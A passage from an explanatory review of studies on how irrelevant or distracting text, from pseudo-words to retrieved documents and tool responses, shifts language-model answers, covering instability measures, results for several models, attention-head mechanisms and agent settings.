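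INS = (|Δ1| + |Δ2| + … + |ΔN|) / N.

Worst-tail degradation (WTD) covers only the questions that suffered most. Sort the changes from the largest loss to the largest gain, and let m be the chosen share of the N questions, rounded up. Then

WTD = −(sum of the first m changes) / m.

Zhang and colleagues use the worst 10%, which is 50 questions on most of their benchmarks.

Suppose a test has four questions. The model's chance of answering correctly falls from 90% to 50% on one question, rises from 30% to 70% on another and stays the same on the other two. The changes are −0.4, +0.4, 0 and 0, so the mean change is 0. INS is (0.4 + 0.4 + 0 + 0) / 4 = 0.2. The worst quarter of the test is the one question where the chance fell, so WTD for that quarter is 0.4.

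Both measures miss some changes. If one passage helps with a question and another hurts equally, their effects cancel out in Δi. They also miss a switch from one wrong answer to another, because INS and WTD depend only on correctness. *StabilityBench* (2026), a test of how models respond to misleading additions to a query, therefore also reports an "Effect Rate", the share of queries on which the answer changed at all.

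### Subtracting the effect of chance

INS and WTD usually come out above zero even if the added text has no effect. Suppose a model answers a question correctly half the time, with or without the text. In 20 tries each, it might get 11 right without the text and 8 right with it, an apparent loss of 15 points. For such a question, chance alone produces an average difference of about 13 points in either direction. Chance gains and losses tend to cancel in the mean change, but INS adds their sizes, and WTD selects the questions with the largest chance losses. Fixing the random seed is not a good solution because, as Wang points out, it works only for exactly the same model.

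Zhang and colleagues estimate the effect of chance by running mock experiments using only the no-context answers. For each question, they draw repeatedly from its 20 no-context answers to form one mock group that represents answers without added text and ten that represent answers with it. Because all the groups come from the same answers, any INS or WTD must be due to chance. They average the results of 1,000 mock experiments to get the noise floor, then subtract it from the measured value.

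About half of GPT-5.5's apparent instability on MMLU-Pro was chance. Subtracting the noise floor of 2.2 points from its raw INS of 4.6 leaves 2.4, and subtracting the floor of 10.6 from its raw WTD of 20.6 leaves 10.0.

Subtracting the whole floor probably removes too much. If a question has a true loss of 60 points, chance will make the loss look smaller about as often as larger, so it adds almost nothing to the average. The researchers also calculated WTD by using half of the answers to pick the worst tenth of questions and the other half to measure the loss, which gave a higher figure in 31 of the 32 combinations of model and benchmark. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, adds that this method picks questions by a noisy ranking, so they may not be the ones truly worst affected. The true worst tenth cannot have a smaller average loss, so the published WTD figures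 are more likely to be too low than too high.

### Results for eight models

The table gives the adjusted results in percentage points. The last three columns show each model's largest value across the four benchmarks.

| Model | Accuracy change, MMLU-Pro | INS, MMLU-Pro | WTD, MMLU-Pro | Largest accuracy change | Largest INS | Largest WTD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Closed-weight** | | | | | | |
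| GPT-5.5 | +0.3 | 2.4 | 10.0 | −0.9 | 4.9 | 12.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | −2.1 | 4.6 | 26.2 | −2.1 | 6.2 | 26.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.0 | 4.3 | 19.7 | −0.9 | 5.6 | 22.7 |
| Grok 4.20 | +0.1 | 5.4 | 21.4 | −1.1 | 6.6 | 22.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | +2.3 | 5.9 | 17.6 | +8.5 | 13.6 | 34.4 |
| **Open-weight** | | | | | | |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | +0.2 | 4.8 | 15.9 | −5.9 | 6.9 | 27.4 |
| Mistral-Large-3 | −3.6 | 8.3 | 47.3 | −3.6 | 11.3 | 53.2 |
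| GPT-OSS-120B | −0.6 | 3.6 | 15.3 | −2.1 | 3.6 | 15.3 |

GPT-5.5's average accuracy never moved by more than 0.9 points, but its chance of answering correctly fell by 12.2 points on the worst-affected tenth of GPQA questions. For Mistral-Large-3, the fall was 53.2 points, enough to make many usually correct answers usually wrong. That figure comes from only 19 questions, and its 95% interval before the noise correction was 49 to 79 points.

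Mistral-Large-3 and GPT-OSS-120B both have open weights, but Mistral-Large-3 was by far the least stable model on MMLU-Pro while GPT-OSS-120B was among the most stable, so open weights don't explain the poor results. A low INS can result from low accuracy. GPT-4.1 had an INS of only 1.0 on Humanity's Last Exam, but it answered just 3.8% of those questions correctly, so there were few correct answers to lose.

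Reynolds shows how to recover the gains and losses from the published figures. INS is the average gain plus the average loss, and the change in accuracy is the gain minus the loss, so

average loss = (INS − change in accuracy) / 2.

On MMLU-Pro, Mistral-Large-3 lost about 6.0 points on some questions and gained about 2.4 on others, both averaged over the whole test. On GPQA, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite gained more than it lost, with gains of about 11 points and losses of about 2.6. It is unclear why three thousand nonsense words would help a model answer graduate-level science questions. These splits are approximate because the noise correction adjusts INS but not the change in accuracy.

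Across all 32 combinations, Reynolds found a median accuracy change of 0.68 points in either direction and a median INS of 6.78. Some of that INS seems to be chance variation, since the median falls to about 4 points after adjustment. Even after adjustment, individual questions typically moved about six times as much as average accuracy.

### Does it matter if the gains and losses cancel?

If accuracy stays the same, the model makes as many mistakes as before, so why should anyone mind?

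Average accuracy can hold steady while answers get worse on the requests people rely on, mainly because people test models before relying on them. Suppose a travel company tries fifty routine requests without any search results, and the assistant gets every one right every time. In use, each request arrives with several web pages. The added text can only lower accuracy on these fifty requests. Any gains will be on requests the company had already decided not to trust the assistant with, so they could keep the overall average steady without helping the company.

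However, stable answers can still be wrong. Reynolds gives the example of 100 questions on which the added text changes nothing, but ten have an expected loss of 0.8 (on a scale from 0 to 1) with or without it. The mean change, INS and WTD are all zero, just as they would be for a model with no such failures. So INS and WTD are useful only alongside the ordinary error rate.

### What a flip looks like

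One MMLU-Pro question asks for 22 / 2 + 9, and the correct option is H, 20. Without added text, GPT-5.4 began with "A. 19", then worked out that 11 + 9 is 20 and changed its answer to H. After the pseudo-words, it again began with "A. 19", but then wrote that 11 + 9 is 19 and kept the wrong answer. Adding pseudo-words can also turn a wrong answer into a right one. Asked which of several vowels lacks a vertical axis of symmetry, GPT-5.4 chose Z, which is not a vowel, without added text, but correctly chose E after the pseudo-words.

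Zhang and colleagues had GPT-5.5 classify the errors on questions where GPT-5.4's accuracy changed by more than 20 points. On MMLU-Pro, calculation errors made up 61.6% of the new errors but 36.8% of the errors that the pseudo-words corrected. On SimpleQA, nearly all the changes involved wrong facts, as expected for a test of factual recall.

### Which questions are affected?

Irrelevant text hardly changes performance on most questions. On MMLU-Pro, the tenth of questions with the largest gains and the tenth with the largest losses together account for 88.3% of the total change. If these were the same questions for every model, developers could find them once and share the list.

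The questions most affected by irrelevant text differ almost completely from model to model. The average correlation between two models' changes was 0.00 on both MMLU-Pro (95% interval −0.02 to 0.02) and SimpleQA. For a typical pair of models, the lists of the 50 worst-affected MMLU-Pro questions shared about 8 questions, while two random lists would share 5. When the researchers split one model's answers into two halves, the changes in one half predicted those in the other fairly well, with an average correlation of 0.73 on MMLU-Pro, so noise does not explain the lack of correlation between models. They estimate that a true correlation of 0.30 between models would have measured at least 0.22.

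*On the Fragility of Tasks under Composition* (2026) describes a milder version of this pattern when models have to do several tasks together. Accuracy losses on individual tasks had a correlation of 0.24 between models, but 0.81 within one model as the number of combined tasks changed. The correlation between two Qwen3 models trained with the same recipe was 0.56. A developer can therefore learn which tasks are fragile for a particular model, but the same tasks may not be fragile for a competitor's model.

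Zhang and colleagues also tried to predict which questions would change for GPT-5.4. Ambiguous wording, as judged by three other models, had no relationship with the changes, but the model's own uncertainty did. They measured uncertainty as s(i, 0) × [1 − s(i, 0)], which is highest when the model answers correctly half the time. Its correlation with the squared change was 0.66, but that number is inflated because both quantities were calculated from the same no-context answers. With separate answers, the correlation was 0.21, and noise would have limited even a perfect relationship to about 0.43. So irrelevant text is more likely to affect a model's accuracy on questions it answers inconsistently, but uncertainty had almost no relationship with whether accuracy rose or fell.

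### The amount and type of text

Ten tokens, or about three pseudo-words, were enough to cause some instability. Longer passages generally caused more. GPT-5.4's WTD kept rising up to 10,000 tokens, but GPT-5.5's stopped rising after 100.

Which questions were affected also depended on the passage's length. For GPT-5.4, the changes after 10 tokens correlated at 0.59 with those after 100 tokens, but at only 0.08 with those after 10,000. Testing a short passage would therefore be a poor way to predict which questions a long one will affect.

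The researchers then gave GPT-5.4 three other types of context: random tokens, random web pages, and a conversation in which it had already answered 20 other questions from the same benchmark. All three caused instability on both MMLU-Pro and SimpleQA. The earlier questions produced the highest INS, perhaps because they most resemble the question being asked. Pseudo-words produced the highest WTD on MMLU-Pro but the lowest on SimpleQA, so meaningless text isn't consistently the most or the least harmful. The questions affected by each type partly overlapped, with average correlations of 0.37 on MMLU-Pro and 0.24 on SimpleQA.

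### Instability during training

OLMo-3 is a family of open models whose developers publish copies from many points in training. Zhang and colleagues tested the 7-billion-parameter version on MMLU, the predecessor of MMLU-Pro, with 1,000 tokens of added text. They read the probability of the correct option directly from the model, so these results contain no sampling noise.

Instability first appeared in the first stage of training, as the model learned to answer the questions. It rose sharply at the start of the next stage, then settled at a lower level. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on example responses, made answers much less stable but barely changed accuracy. Preference training, which uses pairs of better and worse responses, then increased both accuracy and instability.

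Two other open-weight families showed the same pattern. INS rose from 3.7 points in the base version of Qwen3.5-9B to 6.3 in the finished version, and from 6.7 to 8.4 for Gemma 4 12B. Gemma's WTD rose much more, from 24.5 to 40.7. Greater decisiveness may explain some of this, as well as some of the largest shifts in the caution tasks.

Training also changes which questions are affected. The changes in Gemma's base version had a correlation of 0.01 with those in its finished version. A company that updates its model may therefore need to search for the affected questions again.

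### Scatter and directional shifts

Pseudo-words don't favour any answer, so they change a model's answers in both directions. The insurer's report of failures supports the cautious choice in every task, so it mostly shifts answers towards caution. The exposure effect keeps the sign of each change, so it detects this shift, but it can completely miss changes in opposite directions when they cancel out. INS detects those changes but doesn't show their direction.

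For GPT-5.6 Sol, the choice of measure makes little difference. It almost never made the less cautious choice after the negative reports, so nearly all its changes must have been in the same direction. But some of Zheng and colleagues' averages probably hide variation between tasks. Their neutral comments about housing changed the average preference for buying by only −0.3 points, with an interval from −8.8 to 8.1. That wide an interval implies that the effects on the five housing decisions had a standard deviation of roughly 10 points. The negative reports hardly changed Gemma's average, but the interval implies a standard deviation of about 24 points between tasks. The reports therefore seem to have made Gemma less cautious in some tasks and more cautious in others.

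Unrelated text can also push answers in one direction. In *When Irrelevant Text Matters*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026) asked four models yes-or-no questions about images and added a random, unrelated passage from Wikipedia. In most cases, the models said "yes" less often. Qwen2-VL-7B's rate of "yes" answers on the MME benchmark fell by 2.8 points. It fell by 41.7 points when the researchers introduced the same sort of passage as a caption "possibly related to the image".

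They describe the shift with the model's margin m, the logarithm of the probability of "yes" minus the logarithm of the probability of "no". A positive margin means "yes". The margin with the passage is close to a straight-line function of the margin without it:

m(with passage) ≈ a × m(without) + b.

For LLaVA-1.5-7B on POPE, which tests whether a model can tell if an object is in a picture, a was 0.55 and b was −1.05. An original "yes" therefore becomes "no" if its margin was below 1.05 / 0.55 ≈ 1.9, the point at which "yes" is nearly seven times as likely as "no". As this predicts, flips were most common where the original margin was small, which also fits the link between uncertainty and change in GPT-5.4.

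A consistent push towards one answer can look like scatter in correctness. Suppose the right answer is "yes" to half the questions on a test, and a passage makes the model say "no" more often. The model will now get some "yes" questions wrong and correct some of its mistakes on "no" questions. If these changes balance, accuracy stays the same while INS rises. A push towards option A could have the same effect on a multiple-choice test. This can't explain the scatter on SimpleQA, which has no options to favour. On MMLU-Pro and GPQA, comparing how often the model chose each letter with and without the pseudo-words would show whether such a push contributes.

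## What happens inside the model?

Comparing a model's answers with and without added text shows that the answers change, but not why. With open-weight models, researchers can also inspect the calculations that lead to an answer, and alter them to see whether the answer changes. They have done this mostly for factual questions with one-word answers, because the model's score for a single word is easy to follow.

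### From tokens to scores

A language model represents each token of its input as a vector and passes the vectors through a series of layers (32 in Llama 3.1 8B). Each layer adds something to the vector at every position, and researchers call the running total the residual stream. The model predicts the next token from the total at the last position, which we call the answer position.

Attention heads carry information from one position to another. A head at the answer position gives each position in the input a weight w, computes a vector v from the residual stream there, and adds the weighted sum to its own position:

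output = w1 v1 + w2 v2 + … + wn vn, where the weights add up to 1.

After "The capital of Germany is", one attention head might give most of its weight to "Germany" and another to "capital". Each head's weights add up to 1, so any weight it gives to added text leaves less for the rest of the text. The other main components, MLPs, work on one position at a time. At "Germany", for example, they add information associated with Germany.

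After the last layer, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. This score is the token's logit, ℓ, and the probabilities follow from

P(token) = exp ℓ(token) / sum of exp ℓ over all tokens.

Suppose the right answer, "Berlin", has a probability of 90%, or odds of 9 to 1. If its logit falls by 1.1 and the others stay the same, its odds fall to about 3 to 1 and its probability to about 75%. If every logit falls by 1.1, the probabilities don't change. A lower logit for the right answer therefore makes that answer less likely only if the other logits fall by less or not at all.

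### Words become more likely once they have appeared

Contextual entrainment occurs even when the word is unrelated to the question. Niu and colleagues put the single word "Promotion" before a question about the colour of mangoes, and this made "Promotion" more likely as the answer. They found the same effect in GPT-2 XL and four Llama models with up to 13 billion parameters. The distracting words usually started with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000, and the added text could make them 10 to 100 times as likely. Even a hundredfold increase leaves such a word at about 10% or less, so the right answer can easily remain the most likely.

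The meaning of an irrelevant statement affects how much it raises a word's score. Before a question about Greece, the false statement "Japan is in Africa" raised the score of "Africa" more than the true statement "Japan is in Asia" raised the score of "Asia". Neither statement mentions Greece, so neither gives evidence about which continent Greece is in.

To find the attention heads responsible, the researchers gave each of the 1,024 heads in Llama 3.1 8B an on-off switch. They then used an optimisation procedure to maximise the correct word's lead over the distracting word while switching off few heads. For questions about capital cities, this selected 36 heads. On average, the distracting word ranked about 1,757th in the vocabulary without added text and 38th with it. With the 36 heads off, it fell back to about 1,290th.

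However, the correct capital ranked first on average in every condition. The added text cut its lead over the distracting word from 10.8 to 7.7 logits, which still left the capital about 2,200 times as likely as that word. For questions about the inside colour of fruit, the lead with added text was only 0.97 logits, so the correct colour was 2.6 times as likely as the distracting one. Entrainment can therefore change an answer much more easily when the model only weakly prefers the right one.

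The set of heads that produces the effect varies with the kind of question. The procedure selected 30 heads for questions about the languages of countries and 110 for questions about the makers of products. Turning off the 36 heads raised the correct capital's lead to 13.2 logits, well above its lead without any added text, presumably because the procedure rewarded a larger lead whatever its cause.

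### Larger models copy more but believe less

Kukreja, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *Better and Worse with Scale*, measured entrainment in seven Cerebras-GPT models, which range from 111 million to 13 billion parameters. They fitted a power law to the increase E in the distracting word's logit for a model with N parameters:

E = a × N^b.

A negative b means the effect shrinks as models grow. The exponent b was −0.33 for false statements that answer the question and −0.135 for true statements on a similar subject, but +0.09 for irrelevant statements and +0.22 for random words. A tenfold increase in model size therefore cut the effect of false answers by slightly more than half and increased the effect of random words by about 65%. A second model family, Pythia, showed the same pattern with somewhat smaller exponents.

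False statements such as "Germany's capital is Munich" raised the logit of the false answer (here, "Munich") by 9.69 in the smallest model and 2.30 in the largest. The logits of random words rose by 0.82 in the smallest model and 1.97 in the largest. The largest model therefore copied random words more than the smallest one did, but a false answer still had a slightly larger effect on it than a random word.

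The researchers suggest that larger models become better both at repeating patterns and at rejecting statements that conflict with what they have learned. A random word contains no statement to reject, so only the first ability affects it. The researchers did not test this explanation by examining any heads or layers. Part of the increase may come from larger models having larger logits in general, since the correct word's logit without added text grew with an exponent of about 0.13. This is larger than the exponent for irrelevant statements, although the distracting words' own starting logits showed no such growth.

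These results don't show whether the hotel-lobby review would affect a larger model less. The review is meaningful but doesn't contradict anything the model has learned, so the closest category is probably the irrelevant statement, whose effect grew slowly with model size.

### How "Computers are useful" weakens "Berlin"

Entrainment explains why a distracting word's score (its logit) rises, but not why the right answer's score falls. In *The Intrusion Pathway*, Kukreja and colleagues study this drop using the unfinished sentence "The capital of Germany is". Putting "Computers are useful" in front of it lowers the logit of "Berlin" by 1.1. A longer sentence about computers performing mathematical simulations lowers it by 2.3, nearly as much as the false statement that the capital is Munich (2.6).

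The experiments used five base models, which are trained to predict text but not further trained as assistants. Four have about 7 to 8 billion parameters, and the fifth, GPT-2 XL, is smaller.

Adding an irrelevant sentence hardly changed how strongly the MLPs at the subject's position favoured words associated with that subject over words associated with other subjects. This suggests that the sentence didn't disrupt the model's information about the subject, such as "Germany". The MLPs also added associated words at the positions of the irrelevant tokens, so the model processes "Computers" much as it processes "Germany".

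Some attention heads then copy content from the irrelevant sentence to the answer position. When the researchers replaced the information at one word's position with that of another word and kept the attention weights fixed, the heads' output shifted towards the replacement word. The heads can also copy from several words at once, although a weighted mixture of the copied words matched only a small part of what these heads added.

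Other heads, in the middle layers, attend to text that could answer the question. They gave 19 to 27% of their attention to a correct answer in a sentence of the right form, but only about 1% to unrelated text. The text about computers therefore gets little of these heads' attention, yet support for "Berlin" still falls.

To find where the loss occurs, the researchers gave each head an intrusion score:

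score = average of [attention to the added text × loss of direct support for the right answer].

If a head's support for the right answer rises, the loss counts as zero. For example, a head that gives 30% of its attention to the added text, and whose support falls by 0.5, scores 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 on that question. The highest-scoring heads are the intrusion heads, and most of them are in the last third of the model.

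Intrusion heads by definition support the right answer less when irrelevant text is present, so the more informative result is where that loss comes from. Because a head's output is a sum over positions, the researchers could separate the added text's contribution from that of everything else. The table shows the changes for twenty heads per model, measured by how closely their output aligns with each word.

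| Model | Right answer: total change | Right answer: from added text | Distracting word: total change | Distracting word: from added text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.06 | 0.00 | +0.29 | +0.15 |
| Mistral 7B | −0.07 | −0.01 | +0.28 | +0.09 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −0.25 | +0.07 | +2.32 | +2.19 |
| Pythia 6.9B | −0.66 | 0.00 | +2.21 | +1.51 |
| GPT-2 XL | −2.95 | −0.04 | +7.08 | +5.22 |

The added text directly contributes much of the increase for the distracting word, "Computers", but almost none of the loss for the right answer, "Berlin". That loss comes mostly from the same heads drawing less support for "Berlin" from the question, even though the information about Germany is still there.

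Competition for attention is a better explanation for some models than for others. In GPT-2 XL, these heads moved 25% of their attention to the added text, including 9 percentage points from words such as "capital" that specify the requested fact. In Llama, they moved 9%, but 8 percentage points of that came from the marker at the start of the input, which contains nothing about Germany. The loss in Llama came mainly from the answer position itself, so the information there must already have changed.

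The loss was also much smaller when measured against neutral filler of the same length instead of no text. Some of the loss therefore seems to come from having any text before the question, which fits the general rise in errors after product reviews.

The fall in the right answer's logit also overstates the damage. In Llama, a short irrelevant statement lowered that logit by 1.45 on average, but reduced its lead over the strongest competitor by only 0.28, because the competitor's logit fell too. A long irrelevant paragraph reduced the lead by 1.20. In Qwen, short statements raised the right answer's logit by 0.52 on average, so the Berlin example does not represent every model.

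### What happens when researchers change the heads

Interventions give stronger causal evidence than measurements of alignment. The researchers replaced the output of the twenty highest-scoring intrusion heads with the output those heads produce without the added text. After a long irrelevant paragraph, this restored between 22% and 32% of the right answer's lost logit in four models and 74% in Qwen. Replacing twenty random heads restored less than 4%. Intrusion heads therefore cause most of the loss in Qwen, but less than a third of it in the other four models.

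This replacement requires a second run without the irrelevant text, which would be pointless in practice because one could simply use the answer from that run. A mask avoids the second run by preventing selected heads at the answer position from giving any attention to the context. Write P for the part of a head's output that comes from the context, U for the rest, and a for the share of attention on the context. Without the mask, the output is P + U. With it, the remaining weights grow until they again add up to 1, so the output becomes

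U / (1 − a).

If the head gave 20% of its attention to the context, the mask removes P and multiplies everything else by 1.25. The mask therefore strengthens what the head takes from the question as well as removing the distraction.

The researchers chose about ten heads per model using simple factual questions and left out heads that help retrieve useful answers. They then applied the same mask to four harder tasks. Two used the school arithmetic problems with distracting material from earlier studies. HotpotQA has questions that need facts from two Wikipedia passages, and PubMedQA asks about medical abstracts. The measure is

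recovery = 100 × (accuracy with the change − distracted accuracy) / (clean accuracy − distracted accuracy).

Llama, for example, answered 68% of the HotpotQA questions correctly from the two useful passages alone and 18% after the researchers added eight others. With the mask it reached 47%, so the recovery was 29 of the 50 percentage points lost, or 58%. The table gives averages over models and amounts of distracting text.

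| Task | About ten heads masked (%) | Twenty heads masked, including useful ones (%) | Answer-position state replaced (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic, several distractors | 57.3 | 28.8 | 96.7 |
| Arithmetic, one irrelevant sentence | 58.5 | 27.8 | 108.8 |
| HotpotQA | 48.5 | 29.5 | 85.5 |
| PubMedQA | 63.3 | 35.9 | 99.3 |
| **Average** | **56.9** | **30.5** | **97.6** |

Masking about 1% of the heads recovered more than half of the lost accuracy. Masking more was worse because some heads help the model use good evidence. The choice of heads depended little on the task. When the researchers selected ten heads separately for each task, at least nine matched the original set in every model.

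The average depends somewhat on which results it includes. A second summary in the same paper, limited to conditions that tested all three changes, gives 45.3% for PubMedQA, which would lower the overall average to about 52%. Results with the mask also vary irregularly. Llama's accuracy on HotpotQA was 44% with four extra passages, 56% with six and 47% with eight. When one extra abstract had helped Pythia on PubMedQA, the mask lowered its accuracy by nine points.

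It is also unclear why masking the heads helps so much on these tasks when it helps so little on the factual questions used to choose them. In Llama, masking ten heads raised the right answer's logit by only about 0.01 after a short irrelevant statement, compared with the average loss of 1.45. Perhaps the heads matter more when a model writes a long solution and can attend to the distracting text at every step. If so, the Berlin example doesn't fully explain the recovery on HotpotQA.

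The last column of the table reports a much larger change. At every step of writing the answer, the researchers replaced the whole vector at the answer position with the one from a clean run. This recovered 97.6% of the loss. The replacement required the clean run and took place near the end of the model, at layer 30 of 32 in Llama, where the vector already contains an almost finished prediction. We would therefore expect it to recover most of the loss. The result confirms that the damage passes through the answer position, but it doesn't show where the damage began. In a test of single-token answers, the same replacement also worked in models with up to 72 billion parameters, but the researchers did not test the mask on models that large.

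Masking also doesn't identify irrelevant text, so someone has to specify which positions to block. When a factual question came with both a useful sentence and an irrelevant one, blocking the whole context in twenty selected heads made the right answer less likely in Llama, Mistral and Qwen. If a retrieval system could identify the irrelevant sentence, it could delete that sentence instead of masking it.

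### Why a passage might shrink every preference

Wang and colleagues found a straight-line relation between a model's yes-or-no margins with and without an unrelated passage. They propose that competition for attention produces this relation, and they derive such a line from the fact that attention weights add up to 1.

Before a head turns its raw attention scores into weights, it exponentiates them. Write Z_O for the sum of these numbers over the image and the question, and Z_C for the sum over the passage. The share of attention left for the original input is then

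λ = Z_O / (Z_O + Z_C).

If the raw scores for the image and question stay the same, the head's new output is λ times its old output plus (1 − λ) times what it takes from the passage. If the rest of the model responds in proportion, the margin m changes in the same way:

m(with passage) ≈ λ × m(without) + (1 − λ) × m_C,

where m_C is the passage's own pull. The slope of the line is λ and its intercept is (1 − λ) × m_C. For LLaVA-1.5-7B on a test of whether objects are in a picture, the fitted values of 0.55 and −1.05 imply that m_C is about −2.3. The passage therefore pulls towards "no" with odds of about ten to one.

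The slope alone cannot change which answer is more likely, because multiplying a margin by a positive number never changes its sign. But the slope brings margins closer to zero, where the passage's pull can change their sign.

The line fits well, with an R² (the share of variation it accounts for) between 0.74 and 0.90 for LLaVA on four benchmarks. The researchers also reversed the line by subtracting the intercept and dividing by the slope. This recovered most of the lost accuracy on two benchmarks, so most of that loss was a predictable distortion rather than random noise. When they introduced the passage as possibly related to the image, accuracy on the object test fell from 86.1% to 78.0%, and the correction brought it back to 84.6%. A line fitted on the object test raised accuracy on another benchmark from 68.5% to 76.6%, close to the original 78.7%.

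It is less certain that competition for attention causes the line. The researchers derived the formula but did not compare λ with measured attention weights, and a real model has hundreds of heads with different weights. One of their results also fits the formula poorly. Introducing the passage as possibly related made the slope much smaller but hardly changed the intercept. If λ fell from 0.55 to 0.30 and m_C stayed the same, the intercept should move from −1.05 to about −1.6. The new wording may also have changed m_C, but then the formula explains less than it appears to. The researchers describe it as a partial account, not a complete causal explanation.

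### What retrieved documents do to the answer position

The studies of individual heads used short prefixes and mostly small models. In *How Retrieved Context Shapes Internal Representations in RAG*, Yeh and Li (2026) studied retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a model answers with the help of retrieved documents, in three larger models, Gemma3-27B, Llama4-17B and Qwen3-Next-80B. Using questions from four datasets, they measured how far adding documents moved the model's internal vector at the last position of the prompt.

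Researchers compared three kinds of retrieved document: relevant ones, which help to answer the question; distracting ones, which cover a similar subject but don't help; and random ones, which were retrieved for a different question. Random documents often moved the model's internal vector furthest, even though they contained nothing useful. The further the vector moved, the more likely the model was to decline to answer.

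The table shows results, in per cent, for Gemma3-27B on trivia questions it could answer without any document. The tuned version was trained further to follow instructions.

| Document | Base model: correct | Base model: declined | Tuned model: correct | Tuned model: declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant | 92.4 | 3.4 | 90.4 | 3.1 |
| Distracting | 79.5 | 4.7 | 8.5 | 61.8 |
| Random | 89.4 | 3.8 | 1.7 | 97.6 |

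The base model nearly always ignored a random document and gave the answer it already knew, while the tuned model almost always declined to answer. The large movement of the vector also occurred mainly in tuned models. Declining is a reasonable response for a model that has learned to rely on the supplied documents when they contain no answer, so the exact rates probably depend on the prompt. Still, results from base models may not apply to assistants. In Llama 3.1 8B, Kukreja and colleagues found that only about 13 of the top 20 intrusion heads were the same before and after instruction training.

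Yeh and Li also compared layers in Llama4-17B. The vectors for random documents had separated from the others by layer 23, while those for relevant and distracting documents stayed mixed until about layer 35 and never separated completely. On-topic distractions thus seem harder for the model to ignore, which fits the earlier finding that they mislead models more.

One relevant document greatly reduced the harm. Gemma answered 90.4% of these trivia questions correctly with a relevant document alone, 87.7% with three random documents added, and 82.6% with three distracting ones added. On HotpotQA, by contrast, Llama 3.1 8B lost 50 points when eight other passages were added to the two useful ones. Size and instruction training may explain the difference, but HotpotQA questions also require combining two passages. Yeh and Li's models lost accuracy on harder questions too. On questions that need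 several steps of reasoning and that Gemma could not answer unaided, its accuracy fell from 44.3% with a relevant document to 24.2% with all twenty retrieved documents.

### How far this explains a changed decision

These studies identify several ways irrelevant text can affect an answer, but none traces a decision like those in the experiments by Zheng and colleagues. Zheng and colleagues do not identify a mechanism themselves. The study of intrusion heads measures support for one correct word. When an arts centre chooses between folding ten sets of cards and folding eighty, neither option is correct, so the intrusion score cannot be applied directly. Researchers could run a new experiment that follows the difference between the logits of "(A)" and "(B)" instead.

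Copying probably doesn't explain most of these decisions, because the models answer with labels, not with words from the added text. A review of the Aster Q2 might make that name more prominent inside the model, and the model might then connect the name to its label. This could contribute to the mention effect, but no study has traced that connection. Copying is an even less likely explanation for the results in *The Illusion of Robustness*, where pseudo-words changed answers even though the pseudo-words and answers had almost no words in common.

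Competition for attention could explain why meaningless text has an effect, since any text can take up some of the attention weight. But it does not easily explain why the same pseudo-words improve some answers and harm others, or why the affected questions differ almost completely between models. A fixed bias towards one answer, as in the image study, would produce a more regular pattern.

The effect of the insurer's reports is even harder to explain by attention or copying. The negative and positive versions are worded so similarly that they should receive about equal attention and lead the model to copy similar words, yet they push its choices in opposite directions. The model must therefore represent something about what the reports mean, such as whether new procedures tend to fail, and apply it to a folding method that neither report mentions. This resembles how a model uses relevant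 evidence, and it may be the same process. If so, switching off the attention heads responsible could also make the model worse at learning from a report that is about greeting cards.

Researchers could look for this process in the five open-weight models. For example, they could replace the output of selected heads after a negative report with the same heads' output after a positive one, then check whether the choice changes. They cannot do this with the three closed-weight models, whose choices moved most on average, because only the developers can access those models' internal calculations.

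## Does the effect persist in agents that search for themselves?

An agent is a language model that chooses its own steps towards a goal, such as which searches to run and which pages to open. In most of the experiments so far, the researchers put the passage directly in a user message, whereas an agent would receive it in a tool response. Developers train models to give commands in tool responses less authority than a user's words, so other text in a tool response might have less influence too.

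### The same reports as tool responses

Zheng and colleagues tested this with the 24 caution tasks and the five open-weight models. In one version, the report came in a user message, as before. In the other, it came as the response to a tool call. The researchers wrote the call in advance, so the models didn't choose to search. The call was the same every time and gave no hint of whether the news was good or bad.

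The table shows how many percentage points each model moved towards caution for negative reports and away from it for positive ones. A minus sign means the model moved the other way.

| Model | Negative report, user message | Negative report, tool response | Positive report, user message | Positive report, tool response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E4B | 18.5 | 22.0 | 18.5 | 15.2 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 24B | 24.4 | −13.9 | 28.5 | 12.9 |
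| Qwen3-32B | 23.0 | 14.7 | 29.7 | 11.4 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 41.8 | 9.7 | 9.5 | 4.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 37.0 | 8.0 | 19.3 | 8.4 |

When the reports arrived as tool responses, four of the five models still moved in the expected direction after both kinds of report, and seven of their eight confidence intervals exclude zero. But several effects were much smaller. Llama's response to negative reports fell from 37.0 points to 8.0, and Qwen3-30B-A3B's fell from 41.8 to 9.7. Only Gemma responded about as strongly as before.

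Mistral became less cautious by 13.9 points after negative reports and by 12.9 points after positive ones. Since these reports describe opposite outcomes, the presence of a tool call probably caused the change, rather than what the report said. The no-context condition contains no tool call, so subtracting it doesn't remove this effect.

Comparing the two versions of the report directly does remove it, as with the opposing Reddit opinions. The gap between them is the sum of a model's two effects in the table. For Llama, the gap is 37.0 + 19.3 = 56.3 points with user messages and 8.0 + 8.4 = 16.4 with tool responses. Averaged over the five models, it falls from 50.0 points to 18.5, so the content of the reports had a little over a third as much influence when it came through a tool. Gemma's gap stays at 37 points, while Mistral's disappears.

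It isn't clear why. Zheng and colleagues point out that the sender of the passage, its position and the structure of the conversation all changed together. They also used a single prompt format and, it seems, a single order of the options. If so, a model that tended to answer (B) after any tool response would appear less cautious, and that tendency might fully explain Mistral's result. The comparison left out the closed-weight models, whose choices had shifted most with user messages.

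### Why ranking sources does not solve the problem

In 2024, Wallace and colleagues described training models to follow an instruction hierarchy, which ranks a user's instructions above commands in tool responses. This training helps only when instructions conflict. The lobby review contains no command, so a model can lean towards Hotel B without violating the hierarchy.

A stricter rule that nothing in a tool response may affect the model's decision would make searching pointless. Prices and cancellation terms arrive in the same response as the review, often from the same page. The model has to use one sentence and disregard the next, even though both are labelled "tool response". The smaller effects in the table therefore do not necessarily show better judgement. A model that gave less weight to everything from a tool would look steadier in the caution tasks, where the reports contain nothing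 it needs, but it might give too little weight to a cancellation policy.

### Searching when there is nothing to find

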